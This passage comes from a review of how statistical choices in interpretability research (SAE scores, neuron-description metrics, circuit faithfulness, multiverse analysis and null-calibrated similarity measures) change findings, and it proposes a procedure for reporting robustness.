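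Even for the dominant quarter, the composite is a poor way to choose the best SAE, because only one or two of its top ten configurations were among the ten with the highest scores. Some of the 0.71 may also reflect differences between the language models, since average reconstruction error varied by a factor of more than 100,000 between families of SAEs.

### Separating the senses of a word

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests SAEs on words with several meanings. Its benchmark, PS-Eval, has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. For each pair, PS-Eval checks whether the most active latent on that word is the same in both sentences, which should happen if and only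 if the meaning is the same.

Minegishi and colleagues compared SAE designs in GPT-2 small by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Standard ReLU SAEs scored highest, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although researchers had developed JumpReLU and TopK to improve the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. In deeper layers, reconstruction error generally got worse, but specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different latents, improved. They conclude that a better trade-off between error and sparsity doesn't necessarily give more monosemantic features.

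The F1 ranking is weak evidence for this conclusion, as three imaginary SAEs show:

| SAE | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the same latent for a word | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Uses a new latent every time | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Partly separates meanings | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

An SAE that never separates meanings gets a higher F1 than one that does so fairly often, because using the same latent counts as the positive result. ReLU SAEs could therefore lead on F1 by using the same latent more consistently. Specificity has the opposite weakness because an SAE that uses a new latent every time gets a perfect score. Accuracy is safer because both of these useless SAEs score 50%. All four measures ignore every latent except the most active one, even if the second most active latent distinguishes the meanings.

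### Testing the scores for written descriptions

Researchers also describe neurons in words, and they need a metric for how well a description fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 18 such metrics into one framework. Each metric compares how strongly the neuron fires on each input with whether that input fits the description. The framework treats the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so recall is the share of the neuron's activating inputs that fit the description, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron.

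One example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" gets a perfect recall of 1, as "pet" does, because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" gets a perfect precision of 1, because both dogs activate the neuron.

Other metrics fail only when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose that a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs:

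| Description covers | Recall | Precision | AUC | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly those 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 of the 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| The 10 and 10 others | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

AUC is the AUROC that Heap and colleagues used, applied here to activating and non-activating inputs, with ties counting as half. Half of the inputs that fit the last description don't activate the neuron, but these 10 errors are only 0.1% of the 9,990 non-activating inputs, so AUC hardly changes. If the neuron fired on 10% of inputs, the same error rate would lower AUC to 0.94. F1 and correlation don't have this problem because the many inputs that neither activate the neuron nor fit the description contribute little or nothing to them.

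Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two mistakes into tests. The missing-labels test takes the correct labels for a concept and deletes half of them at random. The extra-labels test adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests. It has to do this for real units in vision and language models and for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The results for the real units include:

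| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half of inputs from top examples | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the Jaccard index and the area under the precision-recall curve passed every test. Showing people a neuron's top examples and asking whether the description fits measures only recall, so it can't detect descriptions that are too broad. Mixing top examples with random ones, as Bricken and colleagues also did, reduces the amount of labelling needed, but it makes correlation fail for much the same reason.

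Recall and AUC fail in different ways. On the rare neuron above, AUC ranks the right description first by only 0.0005, so small labelling errors could easily reverse the order. Recall gives both descriptions the same score no matter how many inputs researchers label.

Passing the tests is a minimum requirement and doesn't guarantee that a metric is good. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each metric picked out the correct description for units whose concept they knew, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, though cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. F1 scored 0.81, AUC 0.77 and recall 0.67. Precision scored 0.80 despite failing the missing-labels test.

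These tests matter for polysemantic neurons because a description that covers only one of a neuron's concepts is too narrow. If a neuron fires on dogs and cars, the description "dog" has perfect precision. If the top examples are all dogs, recall is also perfect, and the neuron looks monosemantic on both metrics. Some researchers generate new images from a description and check whether they activate the neuron, but images generated from "dog" would not show that the neuron also fires on cars.

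### Trends that rest on one kind of score

Jermyn and colleagues found that networks with more neurons per layer had more monosemantic neurons. They counted these neurons with the 0.999 cut-off, but they could also check each neuron's response to every feature, so the result is solid for their toy networks. Dreyer and colleagues report a similar trend in image models, where wider and better-performing models tend to have more monosemantic components. Their measures rely on top examples, so the neurons in a wide model could look more monosemantic only because one response is much stronger than the others, even if the weaker ones remain.

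Gupta and Kumar conclude from their index for two stages of ResNet-50 that polysemanticity increases with depth. Label match and nameability may explain part of this trend. The highest-scoring neurons in the earlier stage respond to textures and simple patterns, which occur in many classes of image. A neuron there could mix two unrelated textures and still score low on the index because its clusters don't match class labels. Minegishi and colleagues found that deeper layers in GPT-2 small separate word meanings better, but the two studies used different networks, units and scores, so neither result is evidence for or against the other.

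The finding that dominant latents are less monosemantic has more support, because Zhang and Wang tested it with several scores. Whether the finding extends to larger language models is less clear. Dominant latents scored lower in 65% of the SAEs in their main benchmark, which covers models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and in 75% of the SAEs for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the figures were 42%, 50% and 42%, about what chance would produce.

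## What the cases share and how to report robustness

For each of the nine cases, the table shows which choice changed the result and by how much. The last column shows whether the competing statistics were noisy estimates of the same quantity or measured different quantities.

| Case | Choice that moved it | Size of the shift | Noise or different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where GPT-2 stores a fact | Output metric | The subject's last token matters 4.33 times as much as its middle tokens by probability, 1.22 times by logit difference | Different questions |
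| The indirect object circuit's score | Heads or connections, and the order of averaging | From 87% to an average near 150% | Mostly different questions, with some noise |
| Replacing a removed component | Replacement value | Average loss from 0.0035 to 0.0584 | Different questions |
| Finding the same circuit twice | Sample of prompts, and search settings | Average overlap of 0.56 between samples, and as little as 0.09 between settings | Both |
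| Heads behind in-context learning | Output metric | The ranking of two kinds of head reverses in larger models | Different questions |
| SAE fidelity | Output metric | The SAE that raises the loss less (0.099 against 0.228) has the larger reconstruction error | Different questions |
| SAE quality scores | Null baseline | 0.90 for a trained SAE, 0.87 for a partly random one | Both |
| Steering with SAE latents | Selection of latents | From 0.293 to 0.546 out of 2 | Different questions |
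| Polysemantic neurons | Inputs that count | A second response half as strong as the first lowers one score from 1 to 0.67 and can leave another unchanged | Different questions |

The shifts are in different units, so they can't be ranked by severity. They also can't show how often interpretability findings change with the statistic, because researchers had already disputed all nine findings.

In seven of the cases, the disagreement arises mostly or entirely because the studies address different questions, so testing more prompts would not settle it. A standard output metric would not have prevented most of the disputes either, because the metric was the main source of disagreement in only three. Researchers therefore need a way to report how much a finding depends on all of these choices, not only on the metric.

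### A reporting procedure

1. State the claim and the statistic it implies before running the analysis. "These heads do the task" could mean that they account for most of the total logit difference, which implies a ratio of means. It could also mean that they match the model on a typical prompt, which implies the median gap between the two.
2. List the defensible alternatives for each choice, with a reason for each. If an alternative answers a different question, report it separately.
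3. Run every combination, or a random sample if there are too many.
4. Show the distribution over prompts as well as the mean, including the worst prompts.
5. Put a random or untrained object through the same procedure as a null baseline, and resample the prompts to measure noise.
6. Word the claim so that it holds across the results, or name the settings it requires.

For circuits, Méloux and colleagues distinguish variance, which is how much a circuit changes with the sample of prompts, from robustness, which is how much it changes with the method. To measure variance, they recommend repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and reporting both the average Jaccard index between the circuits and the standard deviation of the circuit error divided by its mean. For robustness, they want researchers to justify their settings, test others, and report when a mechanism appears only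 under some settings.

They also recommend varying the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, they corrupted prompts with noise at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2. A researcher who tests only one amplitude can't know whether another would give the same circuit.

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to attach a caveat to any circuit whose average Jaccard index under the bootstrap falls below 0.8, a tentative threshold. Of the eight combinations of task and model they tested, only the one with a single-edge circuit passes. On newly generated datasets, three clearly pass. Whether a circuit passes therefore depends on how researchers resample, so they should report their resampling method.

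The threshold also needs a null baseline. Two random circuits of k edges, drawn from a network with E edges, have an expected Jaccard index of about k / (2E − k). This is close to zero for a small circuit, so an index of 0.8 would be far above chance. The same index would mean little for the groups of connections that Sheng and Fu compared, where random selections scored almost as high.

### Eight scores for one circuit

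Suppose that researchers score one circuit's faithfulness in eight ways. They ablate either whole components (nodes) or single connections (edges), use either means or resampled values, and average in either order. The invented scores, as percentages of the full model's logit difference, are:

| | Means, ratio of means | Means, mean of ratios | Resampling, ratio of means | Resampling, mean of ratios |
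|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 88 | 104 | 71 | 83 |
| Edges | 121 | 140 | 109 | 126 |

The scores average 105, close to the 100 of a perfectly faithful circuit, because node scores that are mostly too low offset edge scores that are all too high. Only two of the eight scores are within 10 points of 100, and four are within 20. Concluding that the circuit is faithful in half of the analyses would be misleading, because three of those four are node scores, and adding more node analyses to the grid would probably raise the share without any change in the circuit.

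Researchers can measure the effect of each choice by averaging over the other two. Switching from nodes to edges has the largest effect, raising the average by 37.5 points, from 86.5 to 124. Switching from resampling to means raises it by 16 points, as does switching from the ratio of means to the mean of ratios.

Averages like these can hide a choice's effect when that effect changes direction. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Pinpointing Pivot Points* with three yes-or-no choices. Switching either of the first two always changes a model's accuracy by 5 points, but the direction depends on how the other is set. Their average effects are therefore zero, and a simple regression ranks the third choice first because switching it always shifts accuracy by 4 points in the same direction. Rewolinski and colleagues instead compare analyses that differ in only one choice,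 measure the spread within each comparison, and average the spreads.

In the grid above, the two approaches agree. Switching from nodes to edges raises the score by 33, 36, 38 or 43 points, depending on the other settings. The choice between nodes and edges accounts for 73% of the variance among the eight scores, and each of the other choices accounts for 13%. Interactions between choices account for less than 1%.

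Barez and colleagues propose a simpler measure of sensitivity to settings:

sensitivity = (highest result − lowest result) / average result

This gives 69/105.25, or 0.66, for the whole grid, 0.38 for the nodes and 0.25 for the edges. It is easy to compute, but it uses only the two most extreme results. Testing another setting can widen the range but never narrow it, so findings tested under few settings tend to look more robust.

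The grid supports this claim: "When we ablate whole components, the circuit reproduces 71% to 104% of the model's logit difference, depending on the replacement values and the averaging. When we keep only the circuit's listed connections, its logit difference exceeds the model's by 9% to 40% in all four analyses." The researchers could add that every edge score is higher than every node score. They could not write that the circuit "recovers 88% of the behaviour" without naming the settings, or call the graph of connections faithful, since it overshoots in all four analyses.

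### Multiverse analysis

The grid is a small multiverse analysis, a method that social scientists developed because analysts with the same data often reach different conclusions. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe four steps, in which researchers list the decisions they could have made differently, find legitimate alternatives, remove implausible combinations, and run the analysis for each remaining combination. Researchers should also report combinations that fail to run, which published papers usually leave out.

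The usual summary is the robustness ratio:

robustness ratio = average estimate / √(average standard error² + standard deviation between analyses²)

The standard error measures noise from the sample, and the standard deviation measures disagreement between analyses. By convention, an effect is robust if the ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual cut-off for significance at the 5% level.

In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) used the ratio to test whether early-career researchers now publish more than earlier cohorts did when the credit for each paper is divided among its co-authors. Leibel ran 16 analyses for each of five research fields, varying the database, the rule for sharing credit, and two other choices. In chemistry and materials science, the preferred analysis showed a statistically significant rise of 8%, but the robustness ratio was only 0.18. In the life sciences,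 output fell by 9% and the ratio was −3.18, so the decline passed the robustness test. In the health sciences, the direction of the trend depended mainly on the database, and the ratio was −0.05.

For a faithfulness score, the natural quantity to test is the gap from 100. If each score in the grid has a standard error of 4 points, the ratios are:

| Scores | Average gap from 100 | Standard deviation between analyses | Robustness ratio |
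|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | +5.25 | 22.0 | 0.23 |
| Nodes | −13.5 | 11.8 | −1.08 |
| Edges | +24 | 11.1 | 2.03 |

Only the overshoot of the edges passes the test, and pooling all eight scores hides it. Even this result depends on the divisor used to calculate the standard deviation. The table uses the number of scores. If researchers use one less, as they would for a random sample, the ratio for the edges falls to 1.79 and no longer passes. With only four analyses, printing the scores is more informative.

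A deeper problem with the cut-off of 1.96 is that it assumes random sampling. Researchers choose their analyses rather than drawing them at random from a population of possible ones, and they can change the ratio by choosing others. For this reason, Mahale computes no p-values across analyses in the circuit study described below.

### When poor analyses drown good ones

A multiverse can also make a sound finding look fragile. Linde and colleagues discuss a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations of decisions. Auspurg objected that most of these combinations were inferior and that the valid models were lost among misspecified ones, which needlessly erodes trust in science. Linde and colleagues accept the objection, but also warn that a multiverse can make a finding look more robust than it is. Someone with a billion observations could run a million almost identical analyses,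 dropping a different observation each time, and present their agreement as robustness.

Their remedy, taken from Del Giudice and Gangestad, is to ask whether the alternatives for each decision are equivalent. Alternatives that are equally valid ways to measure the same thing belong in one multiverse. If one is clearly better, researchers should drop the others. If the alternatives estimate different quantities, or nobody knows which is better, they belong in separate analyses. In the invented grid, nodes and edges test different hypotheses about the circuit, so the researchers should report two sets of four scores rather than one set of eight. By the same rule, researchers should report separate results rather than an average for most of the disputes in the table of cases.

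Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, show how much pruning can matter. Two earlier studies had disagreed on whether small research teams produce more disruptive papers, meaning papers that later work cites without also citing their sources. Leibel and Bornmann combined the choices on which the studies differed, together with several versions of the disruption measure, into 320 analyses. They then removed those that did not control for differences between authors, did not control for citation counts, or counted citations over only five years:

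| | All analyses | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 320 | 60 |
| Small teams significantly more disruptive | 69% | 97% |
| Standard deviation between analyses | 0.0086 | 0.0035 |
| Average effect of one more team member | −0.0069 | −0.0091 |

A robust effect can still be too small to be important. After pruning, the direction of the effect is clear, but even the largest estimate is below 2% of a standard deviation of the disruption measure for each extra team member. Leibel and Bornmann therefore doubt that it matters for science policy.

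They give a substantive reason for each exclusion. However, they present the results of all 320 analyses before arguing for the exclusions, and controlling for differences between authors moved the estimates towards the final conclusion more than any other choice did. Researchers can avoid the suspicion that they chose exclusions to suit the results by fixing the list of analyses in advance. Linde and colleagues recommend preregistration and, ideally, having independent experts review the list before anyone runs the analyses.

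### A multiverse of circuits

Mahale preregistered a multiverse of this kind for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. It crossed seven choices, including the search objective, the replacement values, the metric and the prompts, and took every option from published code. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement like those a company might file under the EU AI Act, such as "the behaviour depends on a few components in late layers".

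Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, given by 41% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers. The next, given by 28%, attributed it to a few components in late layers. This evidence falls far short of the standard Mahale proposes, which treats evidence as fit to file only if at least 80% of the analyses give the same statement.

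The 73.2% probably overstates the disagreement between equivalent analyses. Two of the four metrics were sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency normally measures how well a circuit works alone, and comprehensiveness how much damage its removal does, so the right circuit may be different for each. Comprehensiveness also supplied about half of the results, because the rule for choosing a circuit's size almost never failed for that metric but found no acceptable circuit in 52% of the analyses overall.

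Holding the metric fixed lowers the disagreement to a fairer 59.4%. Holding circuit size fixed and leaving size out of the statement lowers the disagreement to 27.1%, so more than a quarter of pairs still disagree on whether the early, middle or late layers matter most. Sampling noise contributes very little, since the disagreement fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point when Mahale fixed the random seed that determines the sample of prompts. This small effect doesn't conflict with the sampling variation that Méloux and colleagues found, because these statements are much coarser than lists of edges. The study covers only one model and one task.

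Its null baseline can also mislead unless the circuits compared are the same size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, real circuits gave different statements 27.5% of the time and random ones 42.3%. Without that restriction, random circuits matched to the real ones in size gave different statements 67.7% of the time, which makes the real circuits look less stable than random ones. This happens because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP layer in the model, so all such circuits produce the same statement.

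### Null calibration and converging representations

A dispute about whether neural networks are becoming more alike shows how much a null baseline can change a finding, and how much the finding can still depend on the baseline's design. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their evidence was that similarity scores between vision models and language models rose with the models' capability.

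Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, re-examined this with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 images with captions. They used several measures of similarity, including:

- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure. It compares how similar each model finds every pair of items, and is 1 if the two sets of similarities match up to scale.
- Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. It takes the ten items that each model places closest to a given item and computes the share that the two models have in common.

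Neither measure is zero for unrelated models. For neighbour overlap, the score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of model size. For CKA, the chance level grows with the ratio of dimensions to items. Larger models usually have more dimensions, so their CKA scores can rise even if the models have nothing in common.

Researchers usually add a second bias by comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reporting the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score.

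To correct both biases, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffle the captions, so that images no longer match their descriptions, and recompute the whole statistic, including the search for the best pair of layers. They repeat this many times and take the score that only 5% of results exceed as a threshold:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. After calibration, their scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so the large model now scores lower. The baseline must include the search over layers, because when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, scores for random data still grew with depth.

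Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry is converging. They present this as refining the original hypothesis rather than refuting it.

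In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the two measures differ in more than scale. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are close, whereas CKA also depends on how close they are. To separate these differences, they added a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and then counted the links that two models' trees share. They also made stricter versions of the local and global measures, in which a shared link counts for less if the models disagree about its length.

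After calibration, tree overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. Under a fairly strict requirement on distances, only 5.8% of the local score and 5.5% of the global score remained. Some drop is automatic, because any mismatch in length lowers the score. But the rise with model size also flattened, which is better evidence than the drop itself. You et al. concluded that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

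*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replied to both teams in October. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of vision and language models studied, these links made up about 88% of those that two trees shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats a local one. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but there was no established trend with size.

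Shi and colleagues object to the calibration used by Gröger and colleagues. Taking the maximum over layers makes the chance level rise with the effective number of dimensions, so calibration alone can remove a trend. For the first generation of Llama models, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, either middle or final, and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question.

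The local result also depends on a hidden setting, the number of neighbours. Koepke and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues discuss, found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of items if this number stays the same. The ten nearest of 100,000 items are much closer together than the ten nearest of 1,000, so overlap on the larger set requires agreement on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this. In some of their tests, overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items.

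Researchers should therefore add calibration to the list of alternatives and report results for both the best pair of layers and a fixed pair. A claim that fits the evidence would be: "On about 1,000 images and captions, more capable models agree more on which items are nearest neighbours. Whether they also agree more on overall geometry depends on how we choose the layers."
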